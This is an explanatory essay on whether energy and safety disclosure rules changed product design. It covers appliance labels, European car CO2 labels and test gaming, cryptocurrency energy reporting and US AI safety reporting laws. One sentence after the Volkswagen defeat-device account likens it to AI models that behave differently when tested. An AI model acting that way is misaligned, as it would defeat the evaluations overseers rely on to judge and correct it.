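But manufacturers faced the threat of limits for most of that decade. Nadel and Goldstein (1996), in *Appliance and Equipment Efficiency Standards*, recount that California and other states began adopting their own limits in the mid-1970s. In 1978 Congress replaced the voluntary targets with a requirement that the Department of Energy set national limits. The Carter administration proposed some in 1980, and the Reagan administration then spent years trying to avoid issuing any. Several states considered copying California's rules but found that doing so would save little extra energy, because those rules had already influenced the appliances on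 sale locally. According to the *History of Federal Appliance Standards*, by 1986 manufacturers preferred a single federal rule to many different state ones.

Appliances are a better test than cars of whether labels changed designs, because appliance labels and federal limits arrived a decade apart. But appliances don't show how labels affect design when nobody expects a limit.

### What the Sears catalogues reveal

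The main study is *The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change* (Newell, Jaffe and Stavins, 1999). It uses the price, capacity and energy use listed for each model in catalogues from Sears, then a leading American retailer. The data cover 735 room air conditioners from 1958 to 1993, 415 gas water heaters from 1962 to 1993, and 275 central air conditioners from 1967 to 1988.

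For each product, Newell and colleagues first estimated how much it costs to build a more efficient model. In its simplest form, for air conditioners, the relationship is:

ln *k* = *α* + *β*₁ ln *f* + *β*₂ ln *c*

Here *k* is the cost of making the model, *f* is the energy it uses while running, and *c* is its cooling capacity. *β*₁ is negative because models that use less energy cost more to make. In 1975 it was about −0.4 for room air conditioners, so a model using 10 percent less energy cost about 4 percent more to make. For gas water heaters it was about −3.9, so the same reduction in energy use raised the cost by roughly 40 percent.

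The equation describes a curve of feasible designs, and the average model in the catalogue can become more efficient in three ways. The whole curve can shift, so that engineers can build a model that is both cheaper and more efficient than before. It can tilt, so that extra efficiency costs less relative to other features. Or it can stay in place while manufacturers offer models from a more efficient part of it. The first two are advances in technology, while in the third manufacturers choose differently among designs that are already possible.

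Newell and colleagues then estimated how strongly the average efficiency of the models on offer responded to energy prices. In theory, if buyers weigh running costs correctly, the ideal model's efficiency should rise by 1/(1 − *β*₁) percent for each 1 percent rise in energy prices. With the 1975 figures, a 10 percent price rise should make the typical room air conditioner about 7 percent more efficient, but the typical water heater only 2 percent more efficient, because adding efficiency to a water heater is so expensive. On the study's scale, 1 is this ideal response and 0 is no response. Standard errors are in brackets.

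| Product | Response before labels | Response after labels |
|---|---|---|
| Room air conditioners | 0.001 (0.630) | 1.175 (0.391) |
| Gas water heaters | 0.326 (0.529) | 0.577 (0.277) |

Before labels were introduced, the range of room air conditioners on offer showed no detectable response to electricity prices. After labels were introduced, it responded about as much as theory predicts, over five years. Without the scaling, a 10 percent rise in electricity prices went with an 8.7 percent rise in average efficiency. The response of water heaters to gas prices also became statistically significant, but a 10 percent rise in the gas price added only 1.4 percent to average efficiency.

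These results fit the idea that labels helped buyers notice running costs and that manufacturers adjusted what they sold. But energy prices were also rising in those years, and news reports about the energy crisis could have made buyers just as attentive. Central air conditioners provide a check because they had no compulsory labels until February 1988, at the very end of the data. A general change around 1981 that made manufacturers more responsive should have affected these products too. Newell and colleagues split the central air conditioner data at that date and found only a small, insignificant increase in responsiveness. They conclude that labels had some effect, but that other sources of information may account for part of the change.

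### How much weight can the result bear?

The check with central air conditioners is useful but limited, because it relies on only 21 annual changes. Central air conditioners were also already responding fully to electricity prices without a label (coefficient 1.394, standard error 0.423), so there was little room for a further increase. Newell and colleagues suggest that buyers may look more carefully at running costs when they make a bigger purchase. If so, labels help most with products that people buy without much thought.

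A more basic problem is that the estimates are imprecise. A response can be statistically significant after labelling but not before, even if the change between the two periods is not significant. If the two estimates are independent, the increase for room air conditioners is about 1.6 times its standard error, and researchers usually look for about 2. The increase for water heaters is 0.4 times its standard error, which chance could easily explain. The air conditioner result is therefore suggestive, and the water heater result adds almost no further evidence.

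The dates also make the labels' effect hard to isolate. For water heaters, the study counts 1977 onward as the period after labelling, although labels became compulsory only in 1980. Manufacturers may have prepared early, but several states were also adopting limits in 1977. Energy prices fell relative to other costs during much of the period before labels, while most of the sharp increases came in the mid-1970s and early 1980s. Manufacturers might react faster to rising prices than to falling ones, which would look like an effect of the label.

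Even if the estimates are right, they only describe how labels affected which feasible models manufacturers offered. Newell and colleagues did not test whether labels changed the technology by shifting or tilting the curve of feasible models. Energy prices seem to have tilted the curve for air conditioners, but neither prices nor limits had a clear effect on the overall pace of progress. A manufacturer can raise the average efficiency of its catalogue without designing anything, by dropping its least efficient model. The study also counts models, not sales, so a new efficient model raises the average even if hardly anyone buys it.

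The average room air conditioner on offer in 1993 was about 30 percent more efficient than in 1973. The study attributes about 8 percentage points of this to higher energy prices, 7 to federal limits, and about 13 to progress that neither explains. (The parts do not add up exactly.) In this model a label works only by strengthening the response to prices, so its contribution was probably no larger than the 8 points. Such a label could even work against efficiency when energy gets cheaper, because buyers who consider running costs then have less reason to pay for efficiency, and manufacturers have less reason to offer it.

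### What limits did to the same kinds of product

Limits also changed which models manufacturers offered. Newell and colleagues estimate that between 1987 and 1990, while manufacturers were preparing for the federal limits, the average efficiency of room air conditioners and water heaters rose about 2 percent a year faster than it would have otherwise. The limits mainly removed the least efficient models, although manufacturers were also adding better ones.

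Refrigerators improved much more. Nadel and Goldstein report that the average new refrigerator's annual electricity use fell 62 percent, from 1,726 kilowatt-hours in 1972 to 653 in 1994, and that the largest gains generally came close to the dates of new limits. They work for organisations that campaigned for these limits and helped negotiate them, and they acknowledge that electricity prices and utility rebates contributed. But they also point to Carrier, an air conditioner manufacturer, which argued in 1976 that the market would deliver efficiency. Carrier later supported limits, after finding that its efficient models were hard to sell in places without limits.

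Brucal and Roberts (2015), in *Can Energy Efficiency Standards Reduce Prices and Improve Quality?*, tracked the prices and sales of washing machines from 2001 to 2011. When federal limits changed, manufacturers withdrew old models and launched new ones together, so the average age of the models on sale fell sharply. Prices, adjusted for quality, kept falling, and features unrelated to energy improved too. The thresholds for Energy Star, a voluntary label for efficient products, usually changed on the same dates, so the study can't separate the limits' effect on new models from the label's.

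The washing machine rules also show that what a measurement includes affects which parts of a machine are worth redesigning. Until 2004 the official score counted the energy used for washing but not for drying. A machine that spun faster left less water in the clothes and saved energy in the dryer, but this did not improve its score. The 2004 limit used a new score that included drying, which gave manufacturers a reason to work on the spin cycle.

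### Europe's labels and the rise of diesel

European carmakers spent longer with labels but no binding limits. They had been measuring carbon dioxide in the official laboratory test since the mid-1990s, and from 2001 the European Union (EU) required dealers to display each new car's fuel consumption and carbon dioxide emissions. Binding limits on each manufacturer's average emissions came more than a decade later.

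| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Mid-1990s | The official test starts to include carbon dioxide |
| 1998 | European carmakers promise an average of 140 g/km by 2008 |
| 2001 | Labels become compulsory |
| 2001–2002 | Britain bases its annual car tax and company-car tax on carbon dioxide |
| 2008 | France and Ireland base taxes on new cars on carbon dioxide |
| 2009 | The EU adopts binding limits |
| 2012 | The limits begin to apply |

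The main design change in these years was the move to diesel. Diesel cars made up fewer than a quarter of new cars in western Europe in the mid-1990s, about a third by 2000, and more than half by 2007. This was a full change of design trajectory, since manufacturers developed new generations of engines and fuel-injection systems, and suppliers built factories to make them.

Diesel cars scored well on carbon dioxide because they burn less fuel. Burning a litre of petrol produces about 2.3 kg of carbon dioxide, and a litre of diesel about 2.7 kg. If a petrol car uses 7 litres per 100 kilometres and the diesel version uses 5.4, the petrol car emits 161 grams per kilometre and the diesel 146. The diesel uses 23 percent less fuel but emits only 9 percent less carbon dioxide, which is still enough to move a car into a better label band or a lower tax band.

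The label can't have started the shift, because diesel was already gaining quickly before 2001. Most European countries taxed diesel fuel less than petrol, and the direct-injection engines that manufacturers introduced from the late 1980s had made diesel cars quieter and more powerful. The industry's 1998 promise to cut average emissions gave manufacturers a further reason to sell diesels. It was voluntary, but the European Commission had made clear that it would propose legislation if the industry failed. Average emissions fell from 186 g/km in 1995 to about 154 in 2008, still well above the 140 target, and binding limits followed.

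Britain and Ireland help to separate the effect of labels from that of taxes. In Britain, diesel was taxed at about the same rate as petrol, so cheaper fuel was not the attraction. Diesel's share of new cars rose from about one in seven in 2000 to nearly two in five in 2006, but labels and new carbon-based car taxes arrived together, so either could have been responsible. In Ireland they arrived seven years apart. In 2007, after six years of labels, fewer than a third of new Irish cars were diesels. The government introduced the carbon-based taxes in July 2008, and in 2009 diesels made up more than half of sales. A severe recession began in the same period and may have changed who was buying cars, but such a sudden rise is still much easier to explain by the tax than by labels that had been in place for years.

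The label may still have made the tax possible. A government that wants to tax cars by their carbon dioxide emissions needs an official figure for every model, and by 2001 each European country had these figures. The toxics inventory had similarly helped to prepare for the air pollution law of 1990.

### What the carbon dioxide score left out

The carbon dioxide figure does not measure other exhaust pollution. Diesel cars emitted more nitrogen oxides than petrol cars, and often more soot. Nitrogen oxides irritate the lungs and help form smog, and they matter most in cities, where many people breathe the exhaust. A buyer who chose a car in the greenest carbon dioxide band could therefore be choosing one that was worse for the health of people nearby.

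Europe limited these pollutants but allowed diesel cars to emit more of them than petrol cars. Under the rules that applied from 2005, a new petrol car could emit 0.08 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre and a new diesel 0.25, about three times as much. American limits were stricter and did not favour diesel, and diesel cars remained rare in the United States. The carbon dioxide score, the taxes built on it and the lenient pollution limits all pushed European car design towards diesel.

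Many diesels did not meet even the lenient limits on the road. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had installed software that recognised official emissions tests and turned up the pollution controls during them. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. The fraud concerned the limits on nitrogen oxides, not the carbon dioxide label, but diesel's popularity made its consequences much larger. AI models that behave differently when tested present a similar problem.

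Diesel declined as fast as it had risen. By 2023 it powered fewer than 15 percent of new cars in the EU, as cities restricted older diesels and buyers moved to hybrid and electric cars. European industry had invested in diesel for decades, but even a well-established design can lose its market quickly when taxes, rules and alternatives all change. The diesels already sold, however, kept polluting cities for many more years.

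### Designing for the test

Some carmakers improved their scores without making a different kind of car. In *Car notches*, Sallee and Slemrod (2012) studied American rules under which a tiny change in fuel economy can change a car's label or tax. Labels round to whole numbers, so 24.49 miles per gallon appears as 24 and 24.50 appears as 25. The Gas Guzzler Tax on inefficient cars also has steps. At 22.4 miles per gallon the buyer's price includes a $1,000 tax, and at 22.5 there is none.

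If manufacturers ignored these cut-offs, about as many cars would fall just below each one as just above it. Sallee and Slemrod found that carmakers had adjusted their ratings so that cars just qualified for better treatment, under the labels as well as the tax. This is good evidence that carmakers care about what a label displays, even when no money depends on it directly. It also suggests they may do little in response. An extra few hundredths of a mile per gallon can come from tuning, such as fitting different tyres or slightly adjusting the gearbox, and the driver gains almost nothing.

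European carmakers exploited the test on a much larger scale. In *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, Reynaert and Sallee (2021) compared official laboratory ratings with fuel consumption on the road. In their summary of the research, published by the Cato Institute under the same title, they report an average gap of more than 50 percent for 2014 models. A car rated at 5 litres per 100 kilometres would typically have used more than 7.5. They calculate that about 65 percent of the apparent gains in fuel economy since the policies were introduced were false. If a manufacturer's average rating fell from 160 to 130 g/km, for example, real emissions would have fallen by only about 10 g/km.

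European rules made the fuel-economy test fairly easy to game. It lasted 20 minutes, with gentle acceleration in a warm laboratory, and manufacturers could prepare the car carefully beforehand. An engineer could improve the result by charging the battery fully, choosing tyres that roll easily, or tuning the engine for the speeds in the test. Unlike Volkswagen's software, these methods were mostly legal.

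The timing suggests that labels were not the main cause. Britain's taxes were already using carbon dioxide ratings in 2001 and 2002, an exception to the Cato Institute summary's claim that no European policy depended directly on fuel-consumption ratings before 2007. EU limits and national taxes have since rewarded low ratings. But across most of Europe, labels had been compulsory for years before the policies that Reynaert and Sallee associate with the large and growing gap. A bad figure on a label may lose a manufacturer a few sales, but once that figure determines a fine or a tax, the manufacturer has a stronger reason both to improve the car and to exploit the test.

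Penalties for misreporting can reduce the gap between fuel consumption in tests and on the road. *From Laboratory to Road International* (2017), by the research organisation International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), compared several markets and found that this gap grew most in the EU between 2001 and 2014, and comparatively little in the United States. The ICCT attributes the difference partly to American penalties for manufacturers that misstate fuel economy, while the EU had no central authority that could fine carmakers or recall their cars.

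Buyers do not necessarily lose when manufacturers game the tests. Reynaert and Sallee point out that gaming a test costs less than redesigning a car, and that some of the saving reaches buyers as lower prices. In most of their simulations, buyers gain more from the lower prices than they lose from the misleading ratings. But the cars still emit the extra carbon dioxide, and money that would have gone into better engines goes into improving test results instead.

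### Correcting a label is easier than correcting a limit

American officials also found that their laboratory figures were too optimistic. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Impact of fuel-economy information on new-car and light-truck buyers* (1981) notes that criticism of the programme had grown along with public interest in fuel economy. The EPA responded with *Fuel Economy of Motor Vehicles* (1984), which lowered the figures on labels, starting with 1985 models, to bring them closer to what drivers achieved.

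The fleet limits kept the old method because the 1975 act required the EPA to calculate fleet averages with its 1975 test procedures or with others that gave comparable results. The act exempted labels from this rule, so from 1985 a car's label showed a lower figure than the one used for the fleet average. If the EPA had lowered both figures, the limits would have become stricter without a vote in Congress. A measurement that determines penalties is much harder to change than one that only informs people, because every correction makes somebody better or worse off.

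In Europe, ICCT (2017) similarly recommended that labels show average on-road fuel consumption instead of laboratory results. That year the EU began replacing its test with a longer and more demanding one. The new test reduced the gap between laboratory and on-road consumption for ordinary cars, but the gap remained a serious problem for plug-in hybrids.

### Plug-in hybrids

A plug-in hybrid has both a petrol or diesel engine and a battery that the owner can charge from the grid. This is a real change of architecture, and on short trips with a charged battery the car may burn no fuel. Its emissions depend heavily on how often the owner plugs it in, which no laboratory can measure. The European rating therefore combines test results from a full battery and an empty one, weighting them by an assumed share of electric driving that rises with the car's electric range.

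A plug-in hybrid might emit nothing when running on its battery and 160 g/km when running on its engine. If officials assume that 80 percent of its driving is electric, they rate it at 20 percent of 160, or 32 g/km. If its owner actually does 30 percent of the driving on electricity, it emits 112 g/km on average, 3.5 times its rating.

Plug-in hybrids have emitted far more carbon dioxide on the road than their official ratings. New European cars now carry devices that record their fuel use, and in 2024 the European Commission published results for cars first registered in 2021. Petrol and diesel cars emitted about 20 percent more carbon dioxide than their ratings, while plug-in hybrids emitted about 3.5 times as much as theirs. Owners charged the hybrids less often than the rating formula assumed, and the engine sometimes runs while the battery still has charge, for example during hard acceleration.

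The low ratings were valuable to manufacturers and drivers. A plug-in hybrid rated at 32 g/km of CO2 lowers its manufacturer's average emissions, which the EU limits, and in many countries it has qualified for a subsidy or a lower company-car tax. A company-car driver whose employer pays for petrol gets the tax reduction even without plugging the car in. Manufacturers may profit more from a battery just large enough to earn a good rating than from one large enough to change how people drive.

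The European Commission has started to correct the formula, and since 2025 it has required a lower assumed share of electric driving when newly approved types of car are rated. The recording devices made this possible by letting officials compare the ratings with fuel use in hundreds of thousands of cars, instead of relying on a test that manufacturers had prepared for.

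## Did energy disclosure change how cryptocurrencies work?

A company that mines or sells a cryptocurrency usually can't redesign it the way a carmaker can redesign a car with a poor fuel-economy rating, because the currency's rules are in software that thousands of independent computers run. In September 2022 Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, moved to a design that uses over 99.9 percent less electricity, although neither the United States nor the EU had required anyone to report the network's energy use. Ethereum's move shows that a cryptocurrency's design can change without a reporting mandate. In January 2024 the US government ordered cryptocurrency miners to report their energy use, but it withdrew the order a month later, before there were any results to show what a mandate would have achieved.

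### Why Bitcoin needs so much electricity

A cryptocurrency is a shared record of payments, and its software needs a rule for deciding who adds the next batch. Bitcoin uses proof of work, in which computers called miners make trillions of guesses a second to solve a puzzle, and the first to solve it collects new coins and fees. Miners keep adding machines as long as doing so is profitable. If these rewards were worth $20 million a day and electricity, at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, were the only cost, miners would expand until they used about 400 million kilowatt-hours a day, or 146 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. Under proof of stake, the software instead picks among people who have locked up coins as a deposit, which they can lose if they cheat. Extra computing power doesn't improve anyone's chances, so an ordinary computer is enough.

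More efficient machines don't reduce Bitcoin's total electricity use for long. The US Energy Information Administration's *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024) reports that mining hardware has become steadily more efficient but harder puzzles have offset the gain. In the example, if every miner bought machines that made twice as many guesses per kilowatt-hour, the puzzle would become twice as hard and the electricity bill would return to about $20 million a day. A large, lasting cut requires either smaller mining rewards or a different design.

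### The American survey that lasted a month

Mining grew quickly in the United States after China cracked down on it in 2021. The American share of Bitcoin mining rose from 3.4 percent in January 2020 to 37.8 percent in January 2022. In 2023, eight members of Congress urged the EPA to set up a "mandatory disclosure regime" for miners, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026).

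The US government knew little about how much electricity cryptocurrency miners used. The Energy Information Administration estimated that Bitcoin mining in the country used between 25 and 91 TWh a year, or 0.6 to 2.3 percent of US electricity. It had found 137 mining sites from company reports, news articles and miners' replies to letters from Congress, but it had capacity figures for only 101 of them.

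On 24 January 2024 the Energy Information Administration (EIA) asked the Office of Management and Budget, which approves federal forms, for permission to start a compulsory survey without the usual public consultation. EIA's request, *Cryptocurrency Mining Facilities* (2024), argued that the delay caused by consultation could harm the public. Bitcoin's price had risen about 50 percent in three months, which encouraged more mining, and a cold snap was straining the grid. The survey would cover 82 companies and take each one about half an hour a month. EIA planned to publish articles on the results in the second half of the year.

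The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas' *Notice of Agreement* (2024) sets out what happened next:

| Date in 2024 | Step |
|---|---|
| 26 January | OMB approves the survey for six months |
| 9 February | The EIA proposes a three-year version and invites comments |
| 22 February | The Texas Blockchain Council, a trade group, and Riot Platforms, a mining company, sue |
| 23 February | First answers fall due, and the court temporarily blocks the survey |
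| 26 February | The EIA withdraws the emergency survey |
| 1 March | The two sides file their agreement |

The agency promised to destroy every answer it had received or might still receive. It also agreed to replace its February proposal with a new one, take comments for 60 days, and follow the normal procedure if it decided to survey miners again.

The plaintiffs argued that the emergency procedure was unlawful, but the case settled before the court ruled on this. They also objected to disclosure itself. In a statement carried by Disruption Banking (2024), the council's president complained that the government was demanding sensitive business information under threat of criminal penalties and promising to publish it. The settlement left open whether the government could impose a reporting duty after proper consultation.

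Even a successful survey would probably have done little to change how cryptocurrencies work. The Indonesian factory managers whom Afsah and colleagues studied seem to have learned about their own pollution from the ratings. Miners, by contrast, already watch their electricity use closely because electricity is their main operating cost. Publishing the figures might have embarrassed some companies, helped grid operators plan, or prepared the way for a limit. But miners facing local opposition could have moved more easily than a cement works could, because mining machines are modular and often housed in shipping containers.

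### What the agency has collected since

The EIA tried again in July 2024, when it held a discussion with the industry and planned to publish a new proposal that quarter. Utility Dive reported that one industry representative feared the data might be "weaponized". The Texas Blockchain Council's president said miners would be open to sharing information, but he thought a survey of all data centres would have been fairer than one that singled out Bitcoin.

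No regular federal survey of miners followed in the next year. In August 2025 the agency proposed renewing its ten standing electricity surveys, none of which was a survey of miners (Federal Register, 2025). Its analysts have instead used data that others collect. EIA's *Data centers and cryptocurrency mining in Texas drive strong power demand growth* (October 2024) relied on the Texas grid operator's category of large, flexible customers. The agency expected this group to use 54 TWh in 2025, about a tenth of the grid's total, according to the American Public Power Association. But the category mixes miners with other data centres.

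Texas went further than the federal government in November 2024, when its utility regulator adopted a rule requiring large mines to report their location, owners and electricity demand every year. The rule applies to sites that take more than 75 megawatts and can interrupt at least a tenth of their peak demand, and existing sites had to register by 1 February 2025, according to The National Law Review's *Texas PUC Finalizes Registration Rule for Large Miners of Bitcoin* (2025). Data Center Dynamics reports that companies that don't comply face fines of up to $25,000 a day. A list of mines and their expected demand helps the state protect the grid, which was its aim, but gives nobody a reason to change Bitcoin's software.

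In March 2026 the EIA turned to data centres in general, announcing voluntary pilot surveys in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC, where it had identified 196 companies. An earlier voluntary pilot had received replies from only nine of the 50 data centres contacted, according to the Congressional Research Service. In an April letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, EIA (2026) said it planned a mandatory survey after evaluating the new pilots.

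The agency proposed an annual national survey on 27 November 2026. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that it would cover about 1,400 data centres with at least 1 megawatt of computing capacity, but that the notice doesn't specify whether they would have to answer. The agency would publish only combined figures, so managers couldn't compare individual sites the way Tomar found that managers of industrial plants had. It is unclear how many mines the survey would include. A separate act that Congress passed on 1 December requires the agency to add computing sites to one of its standing surveys, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026).

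### Ethereum planned its change from the start

Ethereum's developers chose proof of stake long before energy disclosure became mandatory. Vitalik Buterin, who conceived Ethereum, published a proof-of-stake proposal called Slasher in January 2014, a year and a half before the network launched. In March 2015 the project published a plan to start with proof of work and switch to proof of stake in the final stage. That September the developers added code, called the difficulty bomb, that would gradually make mining impractical and so force a decision. The switch was much harder than they expected, and they postponed the bomb six times.

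Saving energy was one of the developers' reasons for choosing proof of stake from the beginning. The 2015 plan stated that they didn't want to heat the planet more than necessary. They also thought proof of stake would be more secure for its cost. An attacker who fails under proof of work still owns the machines and can try again, while under proof of stake the network can destroy the attacker's deposit. The developers also hoped to pay out fewer new coins and to depend less on large mining companies.

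Ethereum began running a proof-of-stake network alongside its original one in December 2020, and on 15 September 2022 it switched to the new network and stopped mining. The Crypto Carbon Ratings Institute, a research company working for the Ethereum software firm ConsenSys, estimated that annual electricity use fell from about 22.9 TWh to 0.0026 TWh, or by 99.99 percent. Nobody metered the whole network, so the institute measured the power that typical computers drew while running the new software and multiplied it by the number of computers. For the old network, it based its estimate on total computing power and the efficiency of mining hardware.

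Independent figures support the size of the fall. The EIA, citing the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, puts Ethereum's power demand at 0.005 percent of Bitcoin's. At Cambridge's central estimate of 19 gigawatts for Bitcoin in January 2024, that is about 1 megawatt for all of Ethereum. A single site drawing that much would be far too small to have to register in Texas. This is roughly three times the institute's estimate, but the difference is tiny compared with the reduction. Some miners moved their machines to smaller proof-of-work currencies, but these paid too little to keep most of the machines running, so little of the energy use moved elsewhere.

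This was a full design change, and when it happened, no American or European law had required anyone to measure the network's energy use. The letter from Congress asking for mandatory disclosure by miners came five months later.

### Did public estimates or threatened limits help?

Voluntary energy estimates can't explain why Ethereum's developers originally planned to use proof of stake. The best-known public trackers of Bitcoin's electricity use, from the website Digiconomist and from Cambridge, appeared between 2016 and 2019, after the developers had committed to that plan.

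Estimates of Ethereum's electricity use may have helped its developers finish the switch to proof of stake. Early in 2021, critics used these figures to attack digital artworks sold on the network. In the same months, the developers decided to complete the switch before a large project to increase the number of payments the network could handle, explaining that other systems built on top of Ethereum were already easing congestion. Public criticism may also have influenced them. That May, the Ethereum Foundation, which funds much of the development, used Digiconomist's estimate to promise that the switch would cut electricity use by about 99.95 percent. The figures let the developers show how much electricity the switch would save, but they had already been working towards it for seven years.

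Proposals to restrict proof-of-work mining came even later. In November 2021 two Swedish regulators called for a European ban. In March 2022 a committee of the European Parliament voted down a proposal for minimum environmental standards that could have excluded Bitcoin from the European market. By then Ethereum's proof-of-stake network had been running for 15 months and its developers were rehearsing the switch from proof-of-work. The European debate may have discouraged further delay, but it can't have determined the design.

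Bitcoin faced the same energy estimates, more criticism and a greater risk of a ban. In March 2022 Greenpeace and other groups began an American campaign to make it abandon proof of work, with $5 million from Chris Larsen, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple. Bitcoin kept its design, so published estimates and possible limits were not enough to produce a change where the developers and owners didn't already want one.

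### Europe's disclosures fall on sellers

The proposal for minimum standards failed, but the EU kept a disclosure duty in its Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA), adopted in 2023. Anyone who has to publish a white paper, the formal description of a crypto-asset offered to the public or admitted to trading, must describe the climate effects of the asset's consensus mechanism, which is how the network agrees on its records. Exchanges and other service providers must display similar information prominently on their websites for every asset they deal in. Most of these rules have applied since 30 December 2024, although countries could let existing service providers operate without a MiCA licence until July 2026.

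The basic figure is the network's annual electricity use. If it exceeds 500,000 kilowatt-hours, the discloser must also report other figures, such as the share of renewable energy, greenhouse gas emissions and energy use per transaction. Bitcoin and Ethereum both exceed this threshold, Bitcoin by a factor of more than 100,000. Firms may use estimates where they have no direct data, and they usually need to because they don't operate the miners' machines.

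This arrangement weakens most of the ways a report could influence a currency's designers. European exchanges that list Bitcoin disclose the electricity use of the worldwide network, so none of them can lower the figure by running its own business better. An exchange could stop selling Bitcoin, but it would lose customers to competitors that didn't. Buyers can clearly compare currencies, but someone who wants bitcoin can't choose a version that runs on proof of stake in the way that a car buyer can choose a smaller engine.

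Energy use per transaction can also be misleading. Bitcoin's electricity use depends on the value of the mining rewards, not directly on the number of payments. If a network uses 120 terawatt-hours a year and handles 150 million transactions, it uses 800 kilowatt-hours per transaction. If it handles twice as many, that figure halves, even though the miners use as much electricity as before.

There is no good evidence so far that MiCA has changed any cryptocurrency's design. It came too late to influence Ethereum, and Bitcoin still uses proof of work. New currencies had been choosing proof of stake for years because it is cheaper to run, so if they chose it after 2024, that would be weak evidence that MiCA had an effect. The disclosures may matter more in preparing for a later limit, since MiCA also requires the European Commission to consider ways of reducing the climate effects of consensus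 mechanisms.

### Why Bitcoin has not changed

Nobody can order Bitcoin to adopt a new design. Volunteer and sponsored programmers propose changes to the software, but the people and companies that run it decide whether to install them. If only some accept a fundamental change, the currency splits in two. Ethereum had no owner either, but it had a founder its users trusted, a foundation that paid for development and a published plan to leave proof of work. People who bought ether or mining equipment could have known that mining was supposed to end.

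Bitcoin's miners would lose much more from a switch to proof of stake than Ethereum's did. Their machines contain chips that can do almost nothing except make guesses at Bitcoin's puzzle. The EIA found that a single site can have 10,000 to 20,000 machines. If each cost $2,000, a site with 20,000 would have $40 million of equipment that proof of stake would make nearly worthless. Many of Ethereum's miners used graphics cards, which they could sell to gamers. This is ordinary path dependence, as with the typists who had learned QWERTY, and each new mine adds to it.

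The miners' investments are only part of the explanation, because miners can't decide the matter alone. In 2017 companies that together controlled more than 80 percent of Bitcoin's mining power agreed to a plan to double the space for transactions, a much smaller change than dropping proof of work. Many users and developers objected, and the organisers abandoned the plan that November. Many Bitcoin supporters also know about the electricity use and consider it justified, because they regard proof of work as the source of Bitcoin's security and distrust a system that gives influence to those who already own the most coins.

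A reporting duty could still influence the decisions that miners control, such as where they build and when they switch off. But even a limit on miners may not change the design their machines run. China's crackdown moved much of the industry to the United States and other countries, where miners kept using the same design.

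## What must AI developers measure and report today?

Unlike Bitcoin miners, the companies that build the most capable AI models can redesign their product each time they train a new one. Several laws now require these companies to report on their models' dangers. American state laws require large developers to publish the results of tests that the developers choose. The European Union requires them to test their models and can restrict a model afterwards. None of these laws specifies a dangerous-capability evaluation or sets a score at which a developer must stop.

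| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | A US executive order requires reports of safety-test results |
| 20 January 2025 | President Trump revokes the order |
| 2 August 2025 | EU duties begin for providers of the most capable models |
| 1 January 2026 | California's SB 53 takes effect |
| 2 August 2026 | The European Commission can enforce the EU duties |
| 1 January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect |
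| 1 January 2028 | Illinois starts to require safety frameworks and yearly audits |

President Biden's 2023 executive order covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Their developers had to give the Commerce Department the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do something harmful. The order gave the department no power to block a model that did badly. The requirement lasted less than 15 months, and because the results were confidential, outsiders can't tell whether it affected any model's design.

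### California makes developers publish their own tests

SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. Its main duties fall on developers whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The law requires these developers to publish a framework that describes how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what they do about the risk (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. An incident counts only if the model contributed to it by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

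By the day it releases a new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside testers. It also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary, normally every three months, of the risks from using its models inside the company. Training is usually over by the time either summary is due, so any effect on design would have to appear in later models.

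In SB 53's findings, the legislature calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the law lets each developer choose its own tests and thresholds. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to test every new model with 100 questions about handling dangerous viruses, and to add filters before release if the model gets more than 80 right. A new model gets 85. The developer must publish a summary of the result. If it releases the model without filters, it has broken its own framework, and the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. But the developer can raise its threshold from 80 to 90 if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

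Results are also hard to compare when developers choose different tests. If one model scores 85 and another scores 60 on different questions, the scores don't show which is more dangerous. The benchmarking that Tomar found among industrial plants worked because every plant reported the same gases in the same units.

In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes SB 53 as much narrower and "very light-touch". The new law mostly made existing practice mandatory, since the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, according to the law's findings. Its effect will therefore be hard to measure. The largest companies may behave much as they did in 2025, and the law may matter mainly by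 stopping them from publishing less.

### New York adds a regulator and Illinois adds auditors

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act went through a similar change. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying models that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with lawmakers to rewrite it. She objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the new version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

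The rewritten act, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), dropped the prohibition and copied most of California's reporting duties. It requires frameworks that describe the developer's methods "in detail" and raises the maximum penalty for repeat violations to $3 million. It also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can add reporting and publication requirements without a new act. That power may be the most important difference for design. The office could, for example, require every developer to present its results in the same form, though it is less clear that it could require a particular test.

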